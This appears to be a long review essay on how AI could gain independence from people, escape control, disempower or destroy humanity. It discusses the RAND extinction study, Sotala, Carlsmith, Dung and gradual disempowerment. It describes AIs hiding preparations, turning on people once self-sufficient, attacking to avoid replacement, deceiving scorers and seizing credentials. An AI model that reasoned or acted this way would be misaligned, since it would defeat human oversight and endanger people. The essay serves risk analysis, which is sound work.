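A patient AI could reduce its dependence on people before it acted. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which AIs gain power through a war between their human supporters and opponents. They keep the survivors comfortable and entertained while secretly building enough robots to run a self-contained economy, and they turn on people only once they no longer need them. The story is an illustration, not a forecast, but its order of steps is right for an AI trying to survive.

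### When could machines supply themselves?

Cotra, whose estimates of computing power Karnofsky used, proposes this kind of independence as a milestone for AI progress. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she defines self-sufficient AI as systems integrated with factories, mines, chip plants and robots, so that they need no human work to keep growing in number. If a plague killed everyone, these systems could repair themselves, run their own power stations and make more chips.

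Overcoming physical obstacles is much harder than becoming financially independent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an AI that earns enough to pay for its own computing and treats each server it rents as disposable. Such an AI could keep running after its developer's company closed, but not without people to supply its electricity and accept its money.

Forecasts of when AI will become self-sufficient differ by decades. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects it to take 50 years or longer, if it happens at all. He points out that robots and self-driving cars have progressed more slowly than people expected.

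Forethought's 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how industrial progress might speed up in three stages. AIs would first direct human workers, then robots would build more robots, and finally machines would manufacture things atom by atom. In Forethought's later podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the case for an industrial economy that eventually doubles every week, and how far natural resources would limit it.

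AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates more cautiously that if machines did all the work, physical output would double about once a year, instead of once every few decades. It bases this on the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. With output doubling yearly, a robot industry that began at a thousandth the size of today's industry would match it in about ten years.

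These estimates are of how fast a fully automated economy would grow, not when one will exist. The tables are also too coarse to show whether automation is complete. They combine many products into each industry, and an economy that could make 99.9 per cent of its goods without people might still be unable to make the lenses for a lithography machine. Human specialists could supply the missing 0.1 per cent, but an AI that had got rid of them would be unable to make new chips, even if the rest of its economy were growing fast.

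*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that AIs could escape human interference by building an industrial base on Mars, where they would not need air or farmland. The raw materials seem to be available. The main difficulty is making high-precision components without help from Earth, and the paper estimates that the whole project would take from several decades to a century. AIs that stayed on Earth should need less time because they could start with existing mines and factories, but they would still have to learn to make the same components.

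Robots in late 2026 are a long way from doing all this. Their software has improved, and Third Way, an American think tank, describes a new generation of robots that respond to their surroundings using vision language models, programs that connect what a camera sees with words. But the best public evidence of useful work comes from narrow jobs. In 2025 the company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over 11 months. When 1X began taking orders for a household robot that year, it planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

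Traditional industrial robots can already work alone for long periods. The Japanese company Fanuc has long run a factory in which robots build other robots, with no staff on the floor for up to 30 days at a time. But people deliver the parts and step in when something unexpected goes wrong. A crew of robots that kept a data centre running for a year without anyone entering would be much better evidence for Cotra's forecast than a robot that can fold laundry.

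### Points at which people could intervene

Some sceptics conclude from all this dependence that people will have plenty of chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out their argument in detail. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to

- build it,
- give up control of the energy, chips and other resources it needs,
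- develop a fully automated economy,
- let it have access to weapons of mass destruction, and
- fail to switch it off once it became threatening.

People could intervene at each of these points, so they can prevent the catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, because it would need people as much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to wipe them out, and then turn off the computers. He has since become more worried, mainly about people misusing AI.

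An AI's dependence on people would also let them reward good behaviour. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI populations that need energy, hardware and human cooperation. People support a well-behaved AI with probability s, which is at least 0.5, and an AI that serves only itself with probability 1 − s. If s is 0.9, the well-behaved AI is nine times as likely to get support. If people can't tell the two kinds apart, s is 0.5 and good behaviour earns no extra support. In the model, a coordinated shutdown or a shortage of energy or hardware can also hit every copy of an AI at once, so people would not have to track down each copy.

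Swoboda and colleagues think the best chance to intervene is before anyone builds a superintelligence, but they doubt that people would take it. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. This part of their answer doesn't presuppose superintelligence, because it is about human failures, and people could just as easily fail to recognise a dangerous population of human-level AIs. But a company's refusal to pause in 2023 is weak evidence of what it would do about a much clearer danger.

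Their answer about the later points does presuppose superintelligence. They infer from Bostrom's definition that a superintelligence would be brilliant at finance, persuasion and hacking. It could make a fortune on the markets, break into military networks, hide backups of itself and prepare for any attempt to switch it off. None of this follows for an AI with the abilities of a skilled person, since most skilled people who try to beat the stock market fail.

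The answer fails even for a superintelligence, because getting resources doesn't remove the need for the people who produce them. An AI that became rich through trading could buy any number of chips, but people would still have to make them, and its profits would end if the markets did. A better reply would be that a superintelligence could reduce B by designing better robots and working out what technicians have never written down. That would require superintelligence, or at least a great deal of research by many lesser AIs.

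Some of the later opportunities could disappear even if the AI isn't brilliant. Automating the economy will depend on thousands of companies each deciding whether to buy some robots, not on a single decision, and a Forethought interview about the input-output estimate cites competition as a reason why restraint would be unstable. Swoboda and colleagues point out that switching off an AI embedded in power grids and banks might do enormous damage to society. That would be equally true of a mediocre AI that people had come to rely on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more generally that systems well short of superhuman ability can be hard to control once they are widespread or connected to important decisions.

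The off-switch is useful only while people can manage without AI for longer than AI can manage without people. At present, most of the world could manage without AI for months, and no AI could manage without people for nearly as long. A more intelligent AI could change this by speeding up robotics. People could also change it themselves, by building the robots and forgetting how to do the work that the robots take over.

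## Could an AI that set out to destroy humanity succeed?

An AI that killed everyone while it still depended on human industry would also destroy itself. But it might try anyway if its goals gave it no reason to avoid this, and then it would matter whether it could succeed.

In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported warnings from Anthropic researchers that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. The article described two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either lose control of AI or use it as a weapon. An AI's chances of destroying humanity depend little on whether it developed that aim itself or was given it by a person.

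### The RAND study

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer explains their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate.

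The RAND team defined extinction as the death of every human being, so the collapse of civilisation didn't count. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they gave no probability. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, but the team doubted that such figures help anyone make policy.

One convincing scenario would refute the team's hypothesis, but the team couldn't confirm it by ruling scenarios out, because an AI might use some means that they never examined. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a scenario that would probably kill everyone wouldn't be enough. The study is therefore better evidence about how hard these three methods would be than about whether any method would work.

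### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and heat

Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team concluded that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter (a long cooling caused by smoke blocking the sun) would probably not kill everyone. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

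The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways that AI might cause a nuclear war, according to the study. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might take control of the weapons without authorization. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in human extinction. This finding is narrow, because a war that killed billions of people and left a few million alive would not count as extinction.

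The team was less confident about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, an AI would have to kill all but about one person in two million. The team thought that pathogens that kill nearly everyone they infect were probably possible, but that isolated communities would escape infection unless the AI found a way to reach them. The team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

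Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone either, according to the team, since people could move as far as the poles if necessary. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these, less than the mass of plastic people make every year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, the team calls this a "true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

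### Why somebody would probably survive

Human beings are numerous, widely dispersed and quick to change their behaviour when in danger. Even a tiny surviving fraction of eight billion is a lot of people. Because people are dispersed, an attacker has to succeed everywhere. Suppose 200 groups of people are cut off from one another, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all (0.99^200).

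People adapt to an attack, which makes the attacker's task harder as the attack goes on. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa quarantined arriving ships, and nobody there died of the disease. Western Samoa let an infected ship land its passengers and lost about a fifth of its population. Some communities would isolate themselves as American Samoa did, and they would have a much stronger reason to if they knew the disease killed nearly everybody.

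These defences help more against some of the three methods than others. Warheads destroy particular places, and a disease has to travel from person to person, so distance protects people from both. But a planet too hot to live on would affect every group at once, so the chances in the example would no longer be independent, and having 200 groups would be little better than having one. This is probably why heating the planet came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis.

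Survivors might also die out later. If one person in 10,000 survived, a city of a million would have about 100 people left, many of them too old or too young to have children, and they would have to find food and one another. According to the study, the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild, because they would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster. The study also notes that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill everybody. These are further reasons the study describes extinction as immensely hard to bring about but does not call it impossible.

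### Four things the AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four things listed below. Superintelligence isn't one of them, though it might be the only way to get some of them quickly.

| What the AI would need | What this seems to call for |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No particular level of ability |
| Control of key physical systems | Mostly access, which people might grant or a human-level hacker might steal |
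| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Human-level skill to fool a few people, perhaps superintelligence to hide a vast project for years |
| The ability to operate without human maintainers | Automated industry, which a superintelligence might build for itself and a lesser AI might take over once people had built it |

Even a weak AI system can have the goal of destroying humanity. In 2023, somebody gave that goal to an AI agent called ChaosGPT. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but its efforts failed.

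People are connecting more physical systems to AI every year, including robots, drones, and the controls of water and power supplies. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving hostile AI. In that case, an AI wouldn't need to design its own machines. The paper also says that good security practice, properly applied, could reduce the danger. Nuclear weapons would be much harder to access, because governments have spent decades making sure that nobody can launch them without permission.

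Superintelligence seems most likely to matter for concealment. An AI of ordinary ability can fool one person, or pay people to commit a crime without meeting them, but hiding an industry would be harder. In 2018, atmospheric scientists noticed that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. Making a few hundred million tonnes of gas, even over a century, would require at least 100 times that amount every year. Air samples reveal only the gas that escapes, but suppliers, inspectors and neighbours could also notice factories on that scale. No human organisation has ever kept such a large project secret.

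The AI would have to carry on alone after society collapsed, because it would still have to find the groups that had cut themselves off. Today's data centres would probably fail long before it found them.

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and notes that developers are already building more autonomous systems and have seen some of them scheme and deceive. He still opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics more closely and invest in AI safety research.

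### Gaining control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, replied within weeks with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), which argues that an advanced AI would not be limited to the three methods RAND chose. It accuses the RAND team of trying to predict what something much smarter than themselves would do.

Its other objection doesn't depend on the AI being smarter than anyone. Those who take over a country rarely do it by killing all the inhabitants. In May 1940 the German air force bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after about one death for every 8,000 people. An AI could similarly show its strength, break people's ability to resist and take control. It could then bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

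The figure of one in 8,000 makes conquest look easier than it was. The Dutch surrendered because a much stronger army was already in their country and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. An AI would first need the means to make such a threat believable. Most of the Dutch also expected to survive the occupation. People who knew that their conqueror meant to kill them all would have little reason to surrender, so the AI would have to hide its aim or defeat them by force.

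The occupation is stronger evidence for the Observatory's view than the surrender. The Germans and their helpers murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands. They used population records that Dutch officials had compiled, and Dutch policemen took part in the arrests. Control of the country made killing on that scale possible. But some people survived in hiding because others protected them, and the occupation ended after five years because the Germans could not defeat their enemies abroad. An AI that controlled the whole world would have no enemies abroad, but it would need to keep that control for as long as the killing took.

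### Does the reply answer RAND?

One reader accused the Observatory of changing the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction. The Observatory answered that anyone who controls a population can do whatever they like with it, such as ordering one part to kill another or having a few people make weapons without telling them why. An AI that stayed in control would also have billions of years to act.

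This is a fair reply to RAND's hypothesis that nobody can describe any scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A takeover followed by slow extermination is a candidate, and RAND's work on warheads and diseases doesn't rule it out. However, the Observatory doesn't show that the threat is conclusive, because it says very little about how an AI would take control. It suggests that an AI might manipulate social media, rob banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, and hire people, but admits that all this is speculative.

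Control would change the four requirements. An AI that ruled openly would already have access to factories and weapons, and it would have much less to hide because the inspectors would work for it. It would still have to be able to operate without people before it killed the last of them. But it might not need the objective of destroying humanity. The RAND team included that objective because nobody could carry out the team's scenarios by accident while the rest of the world was trying to stop them. People have driven many species to extinction without wanting to, by clearing land for farms, and an AI that nobody could resist might drive people to extinction without wanting to either.

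The disagreement can be put in a formula. Let c be the probability that an AI gains lasting control of the world, k the probability that extinction follows if it does, and d the probability that an AI causes extinction without gaining control. The total probability of extinction is then

P = c × k + (1 − c) × d

RAND's findings are reasons to think that d is small. The Observatory replies that k could be large, and it surely would be for an AI whose aim is extinction. If, for illustration, c is 5 per cent, k is 20 per cent and d is 0.1 per cent, then P is about 1.1 per cent, and more than nine tenths of that comes from the first term. RAND could therefore be right about the direct methods and still have missed most of the danger. But if c were one in 100,000, the Observatory's scenario would hardly matter, and neither side estimates c.

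So the reply answers RAND's general conclusion by moving the difficulty to an earlier step, when an AI gains control. Fewer warheads and better pandemic surveillance would mostly reduce d, while keeping AI from gaining control would reduce c. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by other RAND researchers, warns that people may be unable to contain an AI that gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

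### Three kinds of disempowerment

Losing control to AI could mean several things, some of which would leave most people's daily lives much as they are. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three meanings.

- *Domination*: AI has illegitimate power over people, so it can get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Not all power over others is illegitimate. A good basketball coach controls the players' training, but with their consent and for their benefit.
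- *Incapacitation*: people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter, friends and work that means something to them.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

These don't have to occur together. Bales imagines that people keep most of the Earth's resources while AIs take over the rest of the Milky Way. People might live very well, but they would have no say in nearly everything civilisation did from then on. He accepts that some readers wouldn't call this disempowerment.

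People don't necessarily lose power when AI gains it. They do if the AI gains power *over* them, but it could gain power *to* do things without reducing theirs. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and other people become healthier. The thesis of instrumental convergence is about the power to do things, since that helps with most goals, so anyone who argues from it to human disempowerment has to explain why people would lose power as the AI gained it.

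The explanation often depends on how far the AI's goals extend. Bales illustrates a far-reaching goal with a share-trading system that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method. The system is much like Grace's AI that maximises a company's revenue.

To leave people with almost nothing, an AI would need both a goal that led it to do so and the power to seize nearly all the world's resources. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require "extremely strong forms of AI empowerment". He thinks the case that AIs would disempower people is fairly strong if they turn out as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine them, far more capable than people and with unlimited ambition. But he is sceptical that they will, and finds the arguments for it speculative. An AI would need much less power for milder forms, in which it might dominate people through its wealth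 or through authority they had handed to it.

Extreme power need not come from extreme intelligence, though, because people might hand a great deal of power to an AI of modest ability. Bales also mentions that many systems, each taking only a little, might together strip people of what they need, as locusts strip a field. He leaves aside how groups of AIs would interact, so his analysis does not settle what Karnofsky's enormous population of human-level AIs could do.

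A superintelligence might be less inclined to rule people than a weaker AI. An AI has reason to seek power over people if it can use their labour or has to fear their resistance. A weak AI couldn't get that power, and a very strong one might have no use for it. Bales calls the range in between a "Goldilocks zone", but he isn't sure that it exists, because any AI strong enough to rule people might already be too strong to need them. Even within the zone, an AI might do better by trading with people than by using force, because people would retaliate with help from whatever AIs they still controlled. None of this would protect people from an AI that wanted the resources they live on.

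Bales treats extinction as separate from all three forms, but he thinks disenfranchisement would make it more likely. Many important decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity continues. If AIs without that concern made those decisions instead, humanity would lose a safeguard, even if no AI wished it harm.

Other philosophers treat extinction and disempowerment together. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, with extinction as one example. He argues that people will be able to build AI capable of this, that competition will lead them to build it, and that some of it will have the wrong goals. This AI will, he argues, try to disempower people because doing so would help with many such goals. He concludes that an AI that is capable of this and tries will succeed.

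That conclusion is premature, because capable agents sometimes fail. The chess engine Leela, for example, fails to win some of the games it starts without a rook. The argument also works only if "disempowerment" means the same thing throughout. An AI that could take over most of the world's governments might be unable to kill the last few thousand people, and if it needed only their obedience, it would have little reason to try.

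## Is there a level of capability below which catastrophe cannot happen?

An AI could fail to take over the world and still kill millions of people in the attempt. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala therefore distinguishes two kinds of advantage. A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term, is a lead large enough for "complete world domination". A major strategic advantage is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which Sotala defines as a risk of serious worldwide damage and at least ten million deaths.

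Suppose an AI attacked civilisation, brought most of it down and was itself destroyed in the collapse. The AI would not end up dominating anyone, so it would not have had a decisive advantage, but its attack would still be a catastrophe.

Ten million deaths is about one person in 800. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19, which is caused by a virus with no intelligence, killed about 15 million people in 2020 and 2021. An AI could also have a major strategic advantage without some of the capabilities that RAND thought extinction would require, such as the ability to keep running with no human maintainers.

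### Ability, access and defences

People worry about superintelligence because it would have whatever abilities a takeover requires. Sotala points out that an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were hopeless at everything else. He calls them crucial capabilities, and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter he was summarising, says in its abstract that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence. Sotala's point also answers people who dismiss the worry because intelligence isn't a single quantity, since a dangerous AI would need to be ahead only in the abilities that matter for a takeover.

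How far ahead an AI would need to be depends on the defences. A new pathogen that would devastate a world with poor disease surveillance might do little harm in a world that could detect it within days and vaccinate within weeks. The same is true of hacking. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a period in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before the same abilities become widely available to attackers. If defenders use this period well, a model that could break into most hospitals' systems today might, unchanged, break into very few in two years.

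The danger also depends on what the AI already controls. Sotala gives the example of a nuclear arsenal. Anyone with the authority to use one could start a third world war with only human intelligence, and an AI with that authority could do so with much less. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If the system had been able to launch missiles itself, a fault in fairly simple software might have started a nuclear war.

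An AI in this position wouldn't have defeated anybody, because people would have given it the weapons. Sotala's example therefore shows that catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence, but not that an AI could overcome determined opposition without it. Governments can also remove this danger without knowing how intelligent any AI is. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

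Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, apply similar reasoning to AI in general. They found that published accounts of "loss of control" disagree about how capable the AI has to be. Some require it to be more intelligent than people and some require superintelligence, while Russell asks only for a "sufficiently capable machine". Because researchers understand the role of capability so poorly, Stix and colleagues advise governments to concentrate on three things outside the AI:

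- its deployment context, meaning what people use it for and where,
- its affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and
- its permissions, meaning what it may do with them.

A model that summarises maintenance reports for an electricity company would be far more dangerous if it could also open circuit breakers without human approval.

This is sensible advice, but it works only if the AI stays within its permissions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no permission to use the internet. A more capable AI is likely to be better at getting access that nobody gave it, so ability and access aren't fully separate. The extremes are the nuclear example, where people have granted all the access and the AI needs almost no ability, and an AI that starts with no access.

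### Attacking too early

Many people expect a hostile AI to wait until it can win. *Treacherous Turn*, an online account of one of Bostrom's ideas, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own values once nobody can stop it. If every hostile AI were this patient, people would never see a failed attack.

Sotala gives a reason to expect AIs to act sooner. If two AIs could each gain a decisive advantage by preparing for long enough, then the longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to act first. Each therefore has reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

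An AI that expects its developer to replace it is in a similar position. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of success if it attacks now and would have a 50 per cent chance in a year, but there is only a 5 per cent chance that it will still be running then. Waiting gives it a 2.5 per cent chance overall (0.05 × 0.5), so it does better to attack now, even though it will probably fail.

This reasoning assumes that the AI's successor would have different goals. A reader on Redwood Research's blog quoted its argument that two misaligned AIs would be unlikely to share goals if their goals were drawn at random from all those consistent with good performance. The reader doubted that this was obvious. Companies often train a new model by methods similar to those used for the old one, so the two models' goals might be similar, and the old model could then leave the attack to the new one.

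The AI may also have something to lose. If cooperating would give it a tenth of what it could get from a takeover, a 5 per cent chance of success isn't worth the risk. People could therefore discourage desperate attacks by offering AIs a deal. The reader who doubted Redwood's claim also worried that AIs might use the threat from their successors to get better terms than they deserved. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that an AI's attitude to a takeover depends on what it would have to do to achieve it, as well as on the result. An AI that disliked killing people might not attempt one even if the odds were good.

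States have sometimes attacked stronger opponents because they expected their own position to get worse. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan's leaders knew that American industry was many times larger than theirs, but they attacked Pearl Harbor that December, while they still had fuel. Japan lost the war, but millions of people died in it.

An AI might also attack because it has misjudged its chances. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer that did not work as they thought. Such mistakes become more likely to matter as the number of AIs grows. Suppose a thousand hostile AIs each have a 1 per cent chance of success, and each will attack only if it thinks it has at least an even chance. Most might estimate their chances fairly well and do nothing, and only those that badly overestimated them would attack.

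In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many organisations develop AIs that are misaligned but not yet enormously capable. Each AI reasons that another may be more powerful, so it turns on humanity despite poor odds, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Some may want only enough independence to protect themselves from the other AIs, rather than to rule the world.

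These attacks would require much less ability than a successful takeover, but the AI would still need some way to kill people on a vast scale, such as a biological weapon. Sotala thinks a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so that the next dangerous AI would do even more damage. But ten million deaths would also give people a far stronger reason to restrict AI than any incident so far has.

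### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI concerns systems that meet three conditions.

1. *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power. It may consist of many smaller systems, as long as together they can do almost all of the work without people.
2. *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo meets this condition. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request may not, because it might not be choosing its words in order to achieve anything.
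3. *Strategic awareness*: it understands about as well as people do what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop someone from turning it off, and it uses this understanding in its plans. AlphaGo fails here because it models only the Go board.

The first condition requires superhuman ability at only some tasks, the second sets no level of ability, and the third requires roughly human understanding. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly planned, and they had at least some strategic awareness, since they sought credentials and infrastructure for later use.

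Carlsmith deliberately set the three conditions low enough to include systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers, and he doesn't claim that a system that meets all three could defeat humanity. He has not yet heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of danger, and he doubts that one exists. One difficulty is that the abilities that confer power change with technology and society, which is similar to Sotala's point about defences.

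The conditions are meant to identify an active danger. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. He expects people to be able to limit the harm from an AI that doesn't seek power, because it can use only the power it already has and won't resist when they intervene. This is usually reasonable, but an AI that already controlled a nuclear arsenal could cause a catastrophe without seeking more power.

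### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

Dung (2024) argues for the more ambitious conclusion that AI *will* permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument has five premises: people will be able to build AI capable of this, they will build it, some of it will be misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, and it will succeed.

Following Carlsmith's first condition, Dung defines "powerful AI" as AI that is superior to humans in some domains that confer power. He uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for AI that is superior to humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities, and "superintelligence" for AI that is as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. He thinks even many kinds of powerful AI could disempower humanity, so his argument doesn't need superintelligence. But it assumes more ability than Karnofsky's human-level AI has.

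The fifth premise is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed whenever it tried. So the objection that capable agents sometimes fail applies to the first premise, which is true only if an AI superior in a few domains would be sure to win.

Dung's main evidence for this is that people dominate other mammals because of their superior cognitive abilities. He adds that AIs would think fast, never tire and multiply quickly, that they might improve one another, and that people would give them access to important systems. Carlsmith makes the good point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Human dominance must therefore depend on something more than a cognitive advantage, such as the accumulated knowledge that Grace emphasises. AIs could use that knowledge too, but the comparison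 with other mammals still doesn't show that superiority in some domains would be enough.

Dung supports the second and third premises by arguing that many companies and states will eventually be able to build such AI, that some of them will be careless, and that only one needs to make a mistake. He isn't reassured by the limits governments have placed on nuclear weapons, because those weapons contribute little to economic growth and everyone agrees that they are dangerous.

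But the more organisations have powerful AI, the more opposition a hostile AI will face. An AI that could overwhelm the world of 2024 might have no chance in a world full of other powerful AIs, so in that world it would not be "capable" in Dung's sense. His reasons for the second and third premises therefore make the first harder to establish. Dung considers whether well-behaved AI would stop hostile AI, but thinks this defence relies on several optimistic assumptions, including that alignment is relatively easy and that the first developer of such AI is responsible. He may be right, but his conclusion holds only if this defence fails.

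Dung invites readers to supply their own probabilities. If a reader gave each of the first four premises an 80 per cent probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and treated the fifth as certain, the conclusion would have a probability of about 41 per cent (0.8^4). With 50 per cent for each of the four, it would be about 6 per cent. Dung treats the result as a minimum, because people might also deliberately use AI to disempower everyone else.

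### Losing influence without a contest

Carlsmith and Dung fear AIs that seek power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without any coordinated attempt by AIs to take it.

Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to do the work. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas gain by supplying it, and because you probably earned the money by doing something useful for someone. Governments also need workers and taxpayers, so they have some reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content.

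If AI did nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would no longer need people in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that would reinforce one another:

- A company that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to one that let AI decide.
- People would stop training for jobs that they expected AI to take, which would give employers even less reason to hire them.
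- A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens.
- Companies that had grown rich from AI could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them richer still.

Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes a similar shift of power and adds that it would make demand for more capable AI grow faster. As machines take over routine tasks, the remaining work requires more flexibility, so there is more to gain from an AI that can do that work too.

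Under these conditions, people might stay rich while losing nearly all their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even basic needs because AIs would outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

No single AI would have to be superintelligent for this to happen. It would be enough for AIs to be better value than people in almost every role. That is still demanding, because many roles involve physical work, and robots in 2026 can do very little of it. Disempowerment could happen even if each AI did exactly what its employer wanted, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AIs would not be enough to prevent it.

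In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of this kind show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. These accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that slows the process. For example, if AI put millions of people out of work, they could vote for politicians who promised to restrict it. Jedlička draws on the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology gives people new options but they decide whether to take them.

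Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that companies would use their money to weaken the resistance, and that anyone who held out against AI would eventually lose to competitors who didn't. This is plausible for a single company, but much less so for a large country that could restrict AI and tax or ban imports from places that didn't. Even such a country might give in if it feared falling behind a military rival.

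Jedlička also argues that people react to what they expect, not just to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of AI could cause upheaval years before AI could replace most workers. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity. It would make a smooth, unnoticed decline less likely, but the outcome might not be better, because the conflict itself could do terrible damage.

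Oil-rich countries provide some evidence about governments that don't depend on taxing their citizens' work. Several monarchies on the Persian Gulf live largely on oil and gas and give their citizens little say. Norway also became rich from oil, but it was a democracy beforehand and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive if they are in place before the money arrives. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, schools and army, so it has not faced the full situation Kulveit and colleagues describe.

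### People who use AI to seize power

A person or a small group could also disempower others deliberately, by using AI to take over a country. The people would choose the goal and work out what they needed to control, while the AI might do the hacking, watch opponents and fly the drones. Together they would meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, even if the AI never made a plan of its own.

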